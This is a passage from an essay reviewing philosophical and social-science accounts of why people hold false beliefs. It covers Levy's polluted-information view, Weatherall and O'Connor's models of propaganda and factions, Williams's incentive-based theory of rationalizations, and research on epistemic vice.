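These cases show that each marker can be imitated, but Levy takes the markers one at a time, and imitating all of them together is harder. Copying the layout of an IPCC report is much easier than recruiting thousands of working climatologists. The philosopher Eric Winsberg similarly argues that laypeople can see for themselves that climate science is sound, because it draws on many disciplines, has a body that summarizes the results, and has survived well-funded hostile scrutiny. Levy answers that climate denial has its own version of each of these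 features. He grants that these versions are much less substantial but says he knows this only because people he trusts have told him. This seems slightly overstated, since both sides usually admit that most climate scientists accept the consensus. The novice still has to take on trust the explanation of why they do.

By 2024 Levy's view had also changed somewhat. In the book he mainly blames pollution for the failure of the markers. In the later article he argues that novices couldn't use them to settle a live dispute even without pollution, because each marker takes expertise to apply. Where a marker is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute has ended, so the markers don't settle the disputes that remain. On this view, the markers let people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which is useful if the original sources are reliable. Much of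 the novice's difficulty would therefore remain even if every fake journal closed.

Edward Krug's work on acid rain shows how little fakery it takes to pollute an information environment. In 1974 a paper in *Science* reported that acid rain was a serious problem across large areas of the United States, and the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed it. In 1983 Krug, a soil scientist in Connecticut, argued that natural processes were mostly responsible for changes in soil acidity. Other scientists refuted him within about a year. But opponents of regulation kept promoting his work, which appeared in *Policy Review*, in *Reason*, and on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and by 1990 National Public Radio was reporting that scientists considered the issue complicated. Oreskes admits in *Merchants of Doubt* that in the early 1990s she used Krug's arguments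 to teach both sides of the "debate" in an earth science class at Dartmouth College.

Krug was a real scientist with a real publication, but his paper was misleading because it kept circulating after the refutation had dropped out of sight. If someone qualified to teach earth science could miss the refutation, a busy voter could hardly have been expected to find it.

### Pollution from inside science

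Universities, journals and scientists also pollute the information environment, mostly without meaning to deceive anyone about the climate or vaccines. Universities certify expertise, but they also compete for students and grants, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the expertise of their staff. Levy describes a Malaysian university that urged its academics to cite one another to raise their citation counts. He adds that universities, including the most prestigious, can be slow to investigate accusations of fraud.

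Publication bias probably matters more. Journals prefer positive findings, such as that a drug works, to reports that nothing happened. Researchers know this and often don't write up their negative results. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, and each has the usual one in twenty chance of finding an effect by luck. On average, one team will find an effect. If a journal publishes that result and the other nineteen teams never write theirs up, a doctor who reads everything in print will find only evidence that the drug works. Some researchers also repeat an experiment until it comes out as they hoped. Levy notes that selective publication is more common in trials that industry pays for.

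Journals vary in quality, and predatory ones will publish poor work for a fee. Even academics find it hard to tell which journals are legitimate. One journal from the publisher Frontiers printed an article linking vaccines to autism, which it later retracted, and another questioning whether HIV causes AIDS, which it relabelled as opinion. The librarian Jeffrey Beall added Frontiers to his list of questionable publishers, but other academics thought he was wrong. Levy considers most of its journals legitimate, and discloses that he has published in some of them. He asks how ordinary readers could be expected to judge journals better than academics do.

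In the worst case he describes, drug companies paid the large scientific publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Elsevier's name made the contents look more reliable than they were. When the deception came out, it made Elsevier and academic journals in general look less reliable.

### When the loss of trust is the harm

Blake-Turner (2020), in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, examines that second kind of harm. He argues that fake news can do damage even if nobody believes it. By fake news he means, roughly, stories that imitate journalism, whose makers want them to spread and deceive people and are not justified in thinking them true. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, describe websites that appeared around 2016 with names, addresses and page designs copied from those of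 small news organizations.

One of Blake-Turner's arguments depends on a theory of knowledge on which you know something only if you can rule out every relevant alternative, and merely drawing attention to an alternative can make it relevant. In 2016 the quarterback Colin Kaepernick knelt during the American national anthem to protest against police violence. Two years later a post claimed that another quarterback, Tim Tebow, had knelt in 2012 to protest against abortion. On this theory, a reader who can't rule the story out no longer knows that Kaepernick was the first quarterback to make such a protest, even if she doesn't believe the story. Many people will object that knowledge should not be so easy to lose. Blake-Turner suggests that the disagreement may come down to a clash of intuitions.

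His argument about trust doesn't need the theory. If people keep meeting fake stories, they may lose confidence in news and testimony generally, or get into the habit of doubting what they hear, and some of what they doubt will be true. This can happen even to someone who makes no mistake. Suppose a genuine journal would report a finding with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. A reader who starts at 0.5 and sees the report should move to 0.90. Now she learns that fake journals exist. She thinks there is a one in three chance that this is one of them, and that a fake would print the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true. The report is then only about 2.5 times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false, so she should move to 0.71. If the journal was in fact genuine, her new caution has taken her further from the truth.

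She is right to be more cautious, given what she knows, but Blake-Turner argues that her caution doesn't undo the harm. In his extreme case, a person has overwhelming evidence that a demon is deceiving her. She should suspend judgement about almost everything, so she would know very little despite reasoning well.

Blake-Turner says he knows of only anecdotal evidence that exposure to fake news lowers trust in this way, so the size of the effect in practice is unclear. Levy's similar claim about scandals in science has a further gap. If psychologists often fail to replicate each other's results, that is a good reason to be wary of psychology, but a weak reason to doubt the temperature record unless climate scientists work under the same pressures and with as few checks.

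### Misleading people with true results

Someone can pollute an information environment without saying anything false. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of someone who remarks that *The Lancet*, a respected medical journal, published an article linking vaccines with autism. The remark is true but leaves out that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies found no such link.

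Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used computer simulations to find out how far a propagandist could get by this method alone. History can't easily answer the question, because the tobacco companies also gave money to politicians and smoking was part of ordinary life, so governments might have been slow to act anyway. In a simulation one can take the propagandist out and see what changes. The model works like this:

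1. A group of scientists can use either of two treatments. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one is in fact better, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse by a certain amount.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Those above 0.5 try it on a fixed number of patients in each round. The others stay with the old treatment and learn nothing new from their own work.
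3. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and all of them revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical, with a belief somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Each of them hears from some of the scientists and revises by the same rule.
5. A propagandist sees every result. In each round he picks out the studies in which the new treatment happened to do worse than the old one, and he sends those to all the policymakers.

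The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues examined the runs in which the scientists came to agree, correctly, that the new treatment was better. Without the propagandist, the policymakers came to the same view a little later, but with him, under many settings, they became almost certain that the new treatment was worse.

He succeeds because good studies sometimes give misleading results by chance, and small ones do so often. Suppose that the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time. In a study of ten patients, the chance that exactly four recover is 0.111. For three it is 0.042, for two 0.011, and for one or none 0.002. Adding these up gives a chance of about 0.17 that fewer than half recover. A study of a hundred patients has a chance of only about 0.017. The same thousand patients can therefore give the propagandist a great deal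 of material or almost none:

| | 100 studies of 10 patients | 10 studies of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given study misleads | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Misleading studies, on average | 17 | 0.17 |
| Chance of at least one misleading study | nearly 1 | 0.16 |

With the ten large studies, the propagandist has nothing to send about five times in six.

Suppose, as in the model, that a policymaker hearing results from the seventeen small studies thinks the treatment must work either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each recovery multiplies her odds in favour of the treatment by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The studies' total effect on her odds therefore depends only on how many more recoveries than failures she hears about.

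In the misleading studies, an average of 3.6 patients in ten recover, so seventeen studies have about 61 recoveries and 109 failures, a surplus of 48 failures. An ordinary study has six recoveries and four failures, a surplus of two recoveries, so the policymaker would have to hear directly from about 24 of the hundred scientists to cancel out the propagandist. If she hears from only ten, a surplus of 28 failures remains, and a belief of 0.25 that the treatment works will fall to about one in 250,000. Someone who saw all hundred studies would count about 600 recoveries and 400 failures and be practically certain that it works.

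(Some studies count twice here, because a policymaker may get the same result from a scientist and from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting. The propagandist was weaker in it, but the pattern was much the same.)

The simulations match what the arithmetic suggests. Policymakers do better when they listen to more scientists, when studies are larger, and when the new treatment is much better than the old. Adding scientists to the field does not generally help a policymaker who still listens to the same few, because the extra scientists also produce more flukes. A long debate gives scientists more time to avoid settling on a mistake, but it can hurt policymakers when the propagandist has the advantage, because it also gives him more rounds in which to send out results.

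The team also modeled a propagandist who funds his own studies and publishes only those that suit him. This strategy works best when each study is as small as possible. With money for a thousand patients, he could treat each patient as a separate study and publish only the 400 or so in which the treatment failed, so that it would seem never to have worked. But selectively sharing other people's results is cheaper, harder to detect, and often more effective.

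Journalists who mean no harm can have a milder form of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. In one version of the model, the policymakers rely entirely on a journalist who reports one result for each side each round. They still move towards the truth, because favourable results are stronger on average, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two at random. The balance never made their beliefs more accurate. This is roughly what happened in Oreskes's classroom.

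Weatherall and colleagues describe their policymakers as rational. The policymakers do apply Bayes' rule without error, but they treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample. Suppose a policymaker knew that there had been a hundred studies and that the propagandist had sent her every unfavourable one. A treatment that worked only 40 per cent of the time would have produced about 63 such studies, so receiving only seventeen would be excellent evidence that the treatment works. The same seventeen studies should therefore lead her to opposite conclusions depending on how she believes they were selected.

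So the policymakers' mistake is a false belief about a source, as Levy's account requires. Whether they are blameless depends on whether they had reason to suspect that the evidence had been selected, which the model does not address. The tobacco companies seem to have understood that such suspicion mattered, since they presented their committee as a supporter of research. Weatherall and colleagues mention that people who suspect someone has filtered the evidence might protect themselves by updating their beliefs differently, but they leave this to future work.

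They call it a "how-potentially" model, which goes a little beyond bare possibility because it is realistic enough to describe something that could really happen. They think the model, together with the documents that Oreskes and Conway collected, gives strong reason to believe that the tobacco campaign helped to delay regulation. The model doesn't show how long the delay was, or how many of today's false beliefs have a similar origin. Both depend on what people actually see and how much of it they believe, which a simulation can't measure.

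### How mistrust produces factions

The policymakers in that model go wrong because they trust too easily, but people can also go wrong by trusting too little. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) uses the example of the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, a diagnosis that some doctors accept and the medical establishment mostly rejects. Establishment doctors regard the others as quacks, while the others think industry influences the establishment. Each group can read the other's evidence but gives it little weight.

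Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They want to know why Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk, when the two beliefs have little to do with each other. Their model has no propagandist, and everyone tests treatments, as the scientists did before, and shares genuine results with everyone else. The only change is that people discount evidence from those who disagree with them.

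The discount follows a formula. When someone reports a piece of evidence, the listener's confidence that it is real is

confidence = 1 − d × m × (1 − p), or 0 if this comes out negative.

Here d is the distance between the two people's beliefs, m is the general level of mistrust, and p is how likely the listener thought such evidence was beforehand. If the two people agree exactly, d is 0 and the listener accepts the report completely. Because of the factor (1 − p), she discounts a surprising report more than one she half expected. She then averages what she would believe if the evidence were real and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by her confidence that it is real. Philosophers call this last step Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey.

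Suppose that Carol, a doctor, gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a new treatment is better than the old one. If the claim is true, the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time, and if it is false, 40 per cent. Her colleague Dan, who gives the claim 0.9, tells her that his latest patient recovered on the new treatment. If she trusted him completely, she would move to 0.6. But their beliefs differ by 0.4, and if m is 1.5, her confidence in his report is 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.7. Her new belief is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54, so it rises by less than half as much as it would have with complete trust.

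Now suppose that Carol also considers Dan's view of genetically modified crops, on which they differ by 0.6. With two subjects, the model uses the straight-line distance between two points on a graph, so d is now the square root of 0.4² + 0.6², or about 0.72. Her confidence in his report falls to 0.46, below the 0.5 she would have given to a recovery had he said nothing, and her belief in the treatment slips to 0.49. Dan's favourable report has made her slightly more doubtful of the treatment because they disagree about crops. In another version of the model, in which factions also form, people in Carol's position ignore the report, and her belief would stay at 0.5.

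Under the formula, people stop learning from each other once the distance between them reaches 1 ÷ m, however surprising the evidence is. On a single subject the greatest possible distance is 1, so people can always learn from each other unless m is above 1. Each further subject that people use to judge one another raises the greatest possible distance, to 1.41 with two subjects and 1.73 with three, so a lower level of mistrust can split them permanently.

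Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. When mistrust was low, everyone usually came to agree, most often on the truth. As mistrust rose, the group tended to split, first on one subject and then on both. People who agreed on one subject kept listening to each other about the second, so their beliefs on the two were more closely correlated than when people judged each subject separately. At very high levels of mistrust, the group could split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. With three subjects, beliefs were still more correlated than they otherwise would have been, though the effect was usually smaller.

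Mistrust also made beliefs less accurate. People who think the new treatment is worse don't use it, so they can learn about it only from people who do, whom they no longer believe.

Weatherall and O'Connor defend the rule by arguing that a person who keeps reaching conclusions you think are wrong will look to you like a poor source. That makes sense if your own opinion is well founded. But people in the model start with random opinions, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to trust others less for guessing differently. Some evidence suggests that real people carry mistrust from one subject to another. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2019), in which people were less inclined to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person did not share their politics. The finding makes the model more realistic, but it also makes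 the rule look less reasonable, since a good record at the task is surely better evidence of skill at it than a person's politics.

The model is pessimistic in another way, because adding a subject can never bring two people closer together. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead base their trust on the subject they agree about most, in which case more subjects would give them more chances to find one they agree on. Carol and Dan might disagree about crops but still trust each other because they have the same view of antibiotics.

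Mistrust does only harm in this model because everyone in it is honest. In the propaganda model, policymakers would have done better if they had discounted the propagandist's reports. People in either model can't tell which one they are in. A rule such as "be more sceptical of people who disagree with you" would help against propagandists but do harm among honest colleagues, and most people presumably live among some of each.

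Weatherall and O'Connor present this as a "how possibly" model, a weaker claim than the one they and Bruner make about propaganda. The model shows that factions can form among people who all want the truth and share real evidence, without any common ideology, economic interest or wish to belong. It doesn't show that real factions form this way, and Weatherall and O'Connor accept that shared causes may also be at work. In the model, chance determines which camp ends up with which belief, even when the camps begin as something like political parties. If false beliefs in real cases regularly turned up among the people who had something to gain from them, mistrust alone could not explain it.

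## The rival view that false beliefs serve the believer's interests

Dan Williams agrees with Levy that people are hard to fool. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us*, an interview, he says that, if anything, people rely too much on their own intuitions and too little on what others tell them. But he thinks this makes political error more puzzling. Someone who asks a used-car dealer all the right questions may accept a flimsy story about a stolen election. Williams's explanation is that people have a strong incentive to be right about the car, but little incentive to be right about politics and often a good reason to be wrong. (Not everyone accepts that people are so shrewd. The article *Belief* argues that they are remarkably gullible, even though they can also reject claims that seem implausible.)

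### What an accurate belief is worth

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most voters know little about politics because a single vote hardly ever matters, so learning about the issues takes more effort than it is worth. Social scientists call this rational ignorance. It explains why some people ignore politics, but Williams points out in The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance* that many badly misinformed people follow politics closely.

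In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, Williams (2020) suggests that some people avoid the truth because knowing it would harm or distress them, not because it is hard to find out. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test, presumably because they dread the result. In politics the harm is often social, since some beliefs signal membership in a group, and a member who gives them up may lose friends or standing.

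Suppose that Erin's friends all dismiss climate change, and that she would pay $200 to avoid the awkwardness of disagreeing with them. She has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote in an election, and the better climate policy would be worth $100,000 to her over her lifetime. Compare this with a disagreement about whether her car needs new brakes:

| | Brakes | Climate policy |
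|---|---|---|
| Her loss if the wrong view prevails | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance that her own view decides the matter | 1 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Expected cost to her of being wrong | $5,000 | $0.01 |
| Cost of disagreeing with her friends | $200 | $200 |

Erin should defy her friends about the brakes, but on climate policy it pays her to agree with them, by a factor of 20,000.

Erin could also believe the scientists and keep quiet about it, but Williams notes that pretending takes effort and risks exposure. If avoiding the worry of pretending were worth even a dollar to her, that would be a hundred times what the accurate belief is worth to her.

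The calculation assumes that Erin thinks mostly of herself. If the better policy were also worth $1,000 to each of 300 million other people, her vote would be worth an expected $30,000 to them in total. She would then need to weigh a stranger's interests only about 1/150 as heavily as her own for accuracy to be worth more than the $200. Erin would notice at once if her friends turned cold, but she will never notice the expected benefit of her vote. Williams's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what people feel than about what they would choose on reflection.

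Williams thinks incentives bias how people look for and interpret information without their being aware of it. On his account, Erin is instrumentally rational, because her belief serves her goals, but epistemically irrational, because she reached it through a biased view of the evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this combination "rational irrationality". Levy would say that Erin weighs her evidence well but has been given bad evidence.

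If everyone in Erin's position does the same, they may all end up with the worse policy. In a 2021 essay, Williams called this a "tragedy of the epistemic commons", because each person gains a little from an error that harms everyone.

### A market in rationalizations

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, Williams (2022) argues that people cannot believe something just because they want to. They must also find reasons for it that seem good to them, which he calls the rationalization constraint. For example, you could not make yourself believe that two and two make five, however much someone paid you. Part of the evidence for the constraint is that people overrate themselves less on traits that have an objective measure, and that voters eventually give up a favoured opinion if the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. The reasons need not actually be good, as conspiracy theories show.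 Williams suspects that people need reasons mainly so that they can defend their beliefs in an argument.

Psychologists have mostly studied how individuals find these reasons for themselves. Williams points out that when many people want to hold the same belief, others can profit by supplying the reasons. In his market in rationalizations, suppliers compete to provide them in return for money, attention or status. The suppliers need not be cynical, and neither side needs to see the reasons as rationalizations.

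This account would explain several features of political media. A rationalization is useless to a buyer who can tell that it is false, so suppliers should mostly sell true but selected facts. Newspapers with mainly Democratic readers do give more coverage to Republican scandals, and those with mainly Republican readers give more to Democratic ones. Suppliers who sell falsehoods also have to discredit anyone who might correct them. The American radio host Rush Limbaugh, for example, told his listeners that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit".

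Demand also varies. When historians uncover a nation's past crimes, for instance, patriotic readers have a greater need for someone to explain them away, so more writers find it worthwhile to do so. Many of these writers earn no money. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, a 2024 interview, Williams argues that groups give trust and status to members who spread the group's beliefs. He notes that Christian doctrine tells all believers to evangelize but only a tiny fraction do, so the content of a belief can't be what drives people to spread it.

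In this market, information is polluted partly because of the audience's motives. The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation had no preference about which treatment was better, and the propagandist misled them, but Williams thinks political audiences often want what the propagandist offers. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality*, he calls it "misguided" to explain bad beliefs by propaganda and popular credulity.

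American television fits this fairly well. In the middle of the twentieth century, when the public was much less divided by party, most people watched a few channels that presented politics neutrally. Fox News started in the 1990s and aimed at conservatives. Its regular audience grew by about half between 2000 and 2004, while the audiences of other cable news channels did not grow. In 2006, MSNBC began aiming at liberals instead of the political centre. But cable television and deregulation arrived in the same decades, and Williams accepts that partisan media also deepen the divisions they profit from.

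Better evidence comes from a study of American newspapers by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), which Williams cites. They found that a newspaper's political slant varied with its readers' politics. After accounting for readers and region, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike than two chosen at random. If owners mainly used their papers to spread their own views, jointly owned papers should have been more alike than that.

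This is good evidence that readers influence what newspapers print, but it doesn't tell us why readers prefer papers that agree with them. The conservative in Levy's account also prefers such papers, because she thinks they are more likely to be right. Williams recognizes this alternative and gives three reasons for thinking that partisans want rationalizations in particular:

- Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments.
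- Republican voters largely accepted their party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media went on arguing that Democrats were a threat. This suggests that what the audience really wanted to believe was that its own side deserved to win.
- When partisans accept a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party, they don't support the party any less.

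None of these is decisive. Voters who defer to their party would also change their minds about trade when the party did, and a single corrected claim may be a small part of anyone's reasons for supporting a party. Levy says that he doesn't listen to climate sceptics because he expects that listening would lower his confidence in something he has excellent reason to believe. A partisan who trusts her own side could avoid the other side for the same reason.

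### Persuading someone who wants to be persuaded

Williams describes his article as "verbal and speculative" and hopes that others will build mathematical models of the market. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, Augias and Barreto (2022) model one part of that market, in which a persuader faces an audience that prefers some conclusions to others.

In their model, a person receives a message and could respond to it by Bayes' rule. But he also enjoys expecting good things to happen, so he shifts his belief towards the pleasanter possibility. The further he moves from the Bayesian belief, the greater the mental strain. The belief he settles on is the one that gives him the most pleasure after subtracting the strain, and it follows a simple formula:

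wishful odds = Bayesian odds × e^(w × D)

Here D is how much better off he would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given what he plans to do, and w measures how prone he is to wishful thinking. If w is 0, he is an ordinary Bayesian. If the claim is bad news, D is negative and he believes it less than he should.

Augias and Barreto apply this to a health agency that wants people to take a preventive treatment. In their example, the risk of catching a disease is either 10 or 90 per cent. Falling ill costs a person 2 units of well-being. The treatment costs 0.5 and removes four fifths of the risk. The expected payoffs are:

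| | Risk is 10 per cent | Risk is 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the treatment | −0.54 | −0.86 |
| Goes without | −0.20 | −1.80 |

A Bayesian should take the treatment if he thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that the risk is high. A wishful thinker with a w of 2 might have evidence that supports a belief of 50 per cent. If he goes without treatment, D is −1.80 + 0.20, or −1.60, and the formula multiplies his odds by about 0.04. He then thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that the risk is high, and sees no need for treatment. He will take it only when his evidence would make a Bayesian at least 69 per cent sure that the risk is high.

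This makes the agency's work much harder. Suppose that people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. The agency decides in advance how its reports will depend on its findings, and people know this rule. Its best plan is to issue a warning whenever the risk is high, and also in some cases where it is low, as long as the warning remains credible enough for people to act on. Bayesians will act on a warning that is right at least 27 per cent of the time, so the agency can get them to take the treatment with a probability of 0.20 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.75. Wishful thinkers will act only on a warning that is right at least 69 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.29.

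By contrast, wishful thinking helps a persuader who wants people to go without treatment. Suppose people start out 80 per cent sure that the risk is high. Bayesians will act on a reassuring report only if it is right at least 73 per cent of the time, but wishful thinkers will act on one that is right 31 per cent of the time. The persuader's chance of success is therefore 0.27 with Bayesians and 0.64 with wishful thinkers. If people think wishfully, someone who tells them what they hope to hear can succeed with much worse evidence than someone who warns them.

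The model can also produce polarization. When a politician makes a public announcement about a proposal, the proposal's supporters and opponents distort their beliefs in opposite directions. These voters draw different conclusions from the same announcement because they want different things, whereas Ann and Ben did so because they trusted different sources.

However, the model supports only part of Williams's account. Its wishful thinkers want comfort, whereas Erin wants to keep her friends. More importantly, they are restrained only by the mental strain of distorting their beliefs, not by the harm they suffer from acting on them, and they distort their beliefs more when more is at stake. Williams expects people to be most biased where mistakes harm them least. Augias and Barreto mention an experiment by Coutts (2019) whose results support mental strain, rather than practical losses, as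 the limit on how far people distort their beliefs. If that is generally true, wishful thinking should be common in medicine and personal finance as well as in politics.

### Does error cluster in politics?

The main advantage Williams claims for his theory is that it explains why people who are sensible about most things go wrong in areas such as politics. Levy denies that political thinking is irrational, and says that people think just as superficially about everything else. He points to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work much better than they do, which psychologists have found in many areas besides politics. Levy argues that we sensibly leave the details to others, and that we notice the results more in politics because we pay more attention to it.

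This answers only part of the argument. Someone who can't explain how a refrigerator works still knows that it keeps food cold. Shallow understanding may be equally common on every subject, but Williams set out to explain confident false beliefs, and people seem to have few of those about refrigerators.

Levy could give a better reply. If people rely on others on every topic, they will go wrong mainly where someone has polluted the information, and people pollute it where they have something to gain. Many have profited from confusing the public about tobacco and carbon dioxide, whereas few would profit from doing so about refrigerators. This explains why false beliefs cluster on certain topics without supposing that the audience wants to be misled.

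Levy also points out that his own theory requires false beliefs to do their holders little harm in the short term. If a false belief soon hurts the person who holds it, the harm is evidence that the belief is false, and a rational person will notice. If Erin were wrong about her brakes, she would find out at the first steep hill, but nothing that happens to her this year will show that she is wrong about the climate. Both theories therefore predict false beliefs where error does little immediate harm, so finding them there does not favour either theory.

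Levy also thinks people are easiest to deceive when they have no other evidence and no motive to check. A clever deceiver will therefore begin by convincing them that the matter isn't very important. Levy says that rewarding people for being conscientious would probably improve their thinking more than trying to teach them intellectual virtues.

This concession narrows the disagreement. Levy accepts that incentives affect how hard people look, while Williams says they also affect which conclusion people lean towards. If Erin simply had no reason to bother about the climate, she should be vague and unsure about it. Her confidence and the fact that her errors favour her own side need further explanation. Williams attributes them to her wish to belong, and Levy to the one-sided testimony of people she trusts.

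Williams reports a finding about American voters that seems to support his view, but Levy can explain it too. During Bill Clinton's first term the federal budget deficit fell by more than half, yet Republicans who were moderately well informed about politics were more often wrong about the deficit than those who knew least. Lack of interest alone can't explain this, but Levy can point out that Republicans who followed politics presumably heard more from Republican politicians and commentators.

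### Conflicts of interest behind conflicts of belief

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in a review of *Bad Beliefs*, objects that Levy pays too little attention to conflicting interests. Levy writes of repairing the epistemic environment and restoring trust, as if the environment had once been clean and everyone wanted it clean again. Schliesser doubts both assumptions. He suspects that nearly all societies have had some authoritative body of knowledge, such as a religion or the advice of elders, and that some people have always had reasons to corrupt it. He cites Downs's observation that politicians have no interest in reducing voters' uncertainty for its own sake. They want a decision that helps their cause, and confusion may help it more than knowledge.

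Financial interests can sustain a dispute long after scholars have settled it. Schliesser quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote in 1966 that the dispute about tariffs had been over, intellectually, for more than a century. Tullock said it continued because some people made their living by finding arguments for tariffs, and others thought they might one day need those people's help. He describes a market in rationalizations, but its customers are industries with money at stake rather than ordinary people who want to fit in.

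In a note to the review, Schliesser adds that public battles over belief may be proxies for battles over interests. A coal miner might dispute the temperature record when his real objection is that a carbon tax would close the mine. If so, showing him better evidence might change what he says about the record without changing his vote.

But the miner's interest can explain his belief only indirectly, through other people, because his opinion has no more effect on the tax than Erin's has on climate policy. If he has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter and his job is worth $500,000 to him, a belief that leads him to vote against the tax earns him an expected five cents. His workmates and his town may make life difficult for anyone who sides with the scientists, as Williams would expect. Or the mining company, which has far more to gain and far more influence, may fill the town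 with misleading information, as Levy would expect. Schliesser's point is compatible with either theory, but makes it less likely that pollution is an accident that all sides would be glad to clean up.

### Where the predictions differ

In his 2024 interview with Hear This Idea, Williams grants that people can reach false beliefs while being "perfectly rational", because they have seen selective evidence or trusted the wrong people. He reserves the strategic explanation for certain cases in religion and politics. Levy claims only that most bad beliefs arise rationally. Each theory could therefore be right about some people, and the question is how many.

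Suppose Erin takes a job where nobody talks about the climate, but she still gets her news from the same channel. She no longer gains anything by doubting the scientists, so on Williams's theory her doubts should begin to weaken, unless she still thinks of herself as one of the old group. Levy would expect little change, since her evidence is much the same.

Now suppose she is thinking of buying a house on a low stretch of coast. An error about sea levels could cost her a lot of money, so Williams would expect her to start taking the forecasts seriously. Levy would also expect her to check more carefully, but with the people she trusts. If they all tell her the sea isn't rising, she may buy the house with more confidence than before.

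If Erin's news channel began to report climate science accurately, Levy would expect her to change her mind quickly, provided she still trusted the channel, while Williams would expect her to look for another channel that told her what she wanted to hear. But if her friends and her party changed their minds too, both would expect her to do the same, because the people whose word she takes as evidence are also the people whose approval she wants. An experiment to distinguish the two theories would have to change what she hears from sources she trusts without changing what her friends expect of her.

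## The rival view that the fault lies in how individuals think

Two people can have the same friends, watch the same news channel and gain equally from agreeing with those around them, yet only one comes to doubt climate science. Polluted information and incentives can't explain the difference if they share both. Many philosophers and psychologists therefore look at how each person thinks. Some blame bad intellectual character, and others blame a failure to stop and think. Gadsby also looks for the cause in the believer's mind, but in automatic processes that everyone shares.

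### Epistemic vice

The philosopher Quassim Cassam, author of *Vices of the Mind* (2019), is a leading source for explanations that appeal to epistemic vices. These are character traits or habits of thought, such as closed-mindedness, that obstruct knowledge. *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation* (Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin, 2021) describes his account as one on which a trait can be a vice whatever the motive behind it. Other philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, require a bad motive, such as not caring about the truth. Cassam holds that a vice always leaves a person open to criticism and sometimes to blame, which distinguishes it from low intelligence caused by lead poisoning.

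Peels (2023), in *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism*, spells out what a vice explanation claims. If closed-mindedness fully explains a man's belief in a conspiracy, he would not have held it had he been more open-minded. He still has reasons for it, such as testimony he has heard or studies he has read about. The vice is supposed to explain why he finds those reasons convincing and ignores the rest. Levy would instead explain this by the man's beliefs about whom to trust.

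One objection is that people don't have such stable characters. In an early experiment that Peels describes, Hartshorne and May found that students cheated on tests in some subjects but not in others. Peels thinks vice explanations can survive such evidence if philosophers refine them. But the evidence should make us wary of calling someone dogmatic because of his views on vaccines. If he listens carefully to mechanics and plumbers, a general trait of dogmatism can't fully explain those views.

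Meyer and colleagues made a ten-statement scale to measure epistemic vice. People rate how far they agree with each statement from 1 to 5. Four statements measure indifference to the truth (for example, "I am not very interested in understanding things"), and the other six measure rigidity (for example, "I tend to be too confident in my opinions").

In May 2020 they gave the scale to 998 American adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants also judged ten myths about Covid-19, taken from a World Health Organization list. For instance, 16 per cent thought it probably or definitely true that adding pepper to meals prevents the disease, and 13 per cent said the same of drinking methanol, ethanol or bleach. People with high vice scores accepted far more of the myths:

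| Average vice score | Number of people | Accepted at most one myth | Accepted about half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 751 | 89% | 2% |
| Between 3 and 4 | 169 | 27% | 30% |
| Above 4 | 78 | 5% | 80% |

The correlation between the vice score and acceptance of the myths was 0.76, which is very high for a psychological questionnaire. The correlation with political affiliation was less than a third of that. Age, education, politics and other demographic facts together accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in acceptance of the myths, and adding the vice scale raised this to 63 per cent. Even after the researchers had included every other measure in the study, adding the scale raised the figure from 58 to 67 per cent. The researchers note that such a study can't show that vice causes the beliefs.

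Levy doubts that the scale measures vice at all. Anyone can see what the statements are meant to measure, so a person who agrees that he does "not much enjoy gaining knowledge" may not be giving a serious answer. Levy suspects that high scores mostly come from trolls, who give outrageous answers for fun, or from expressive responding, in which people show support for a side by reporting beliefs they don't hold.

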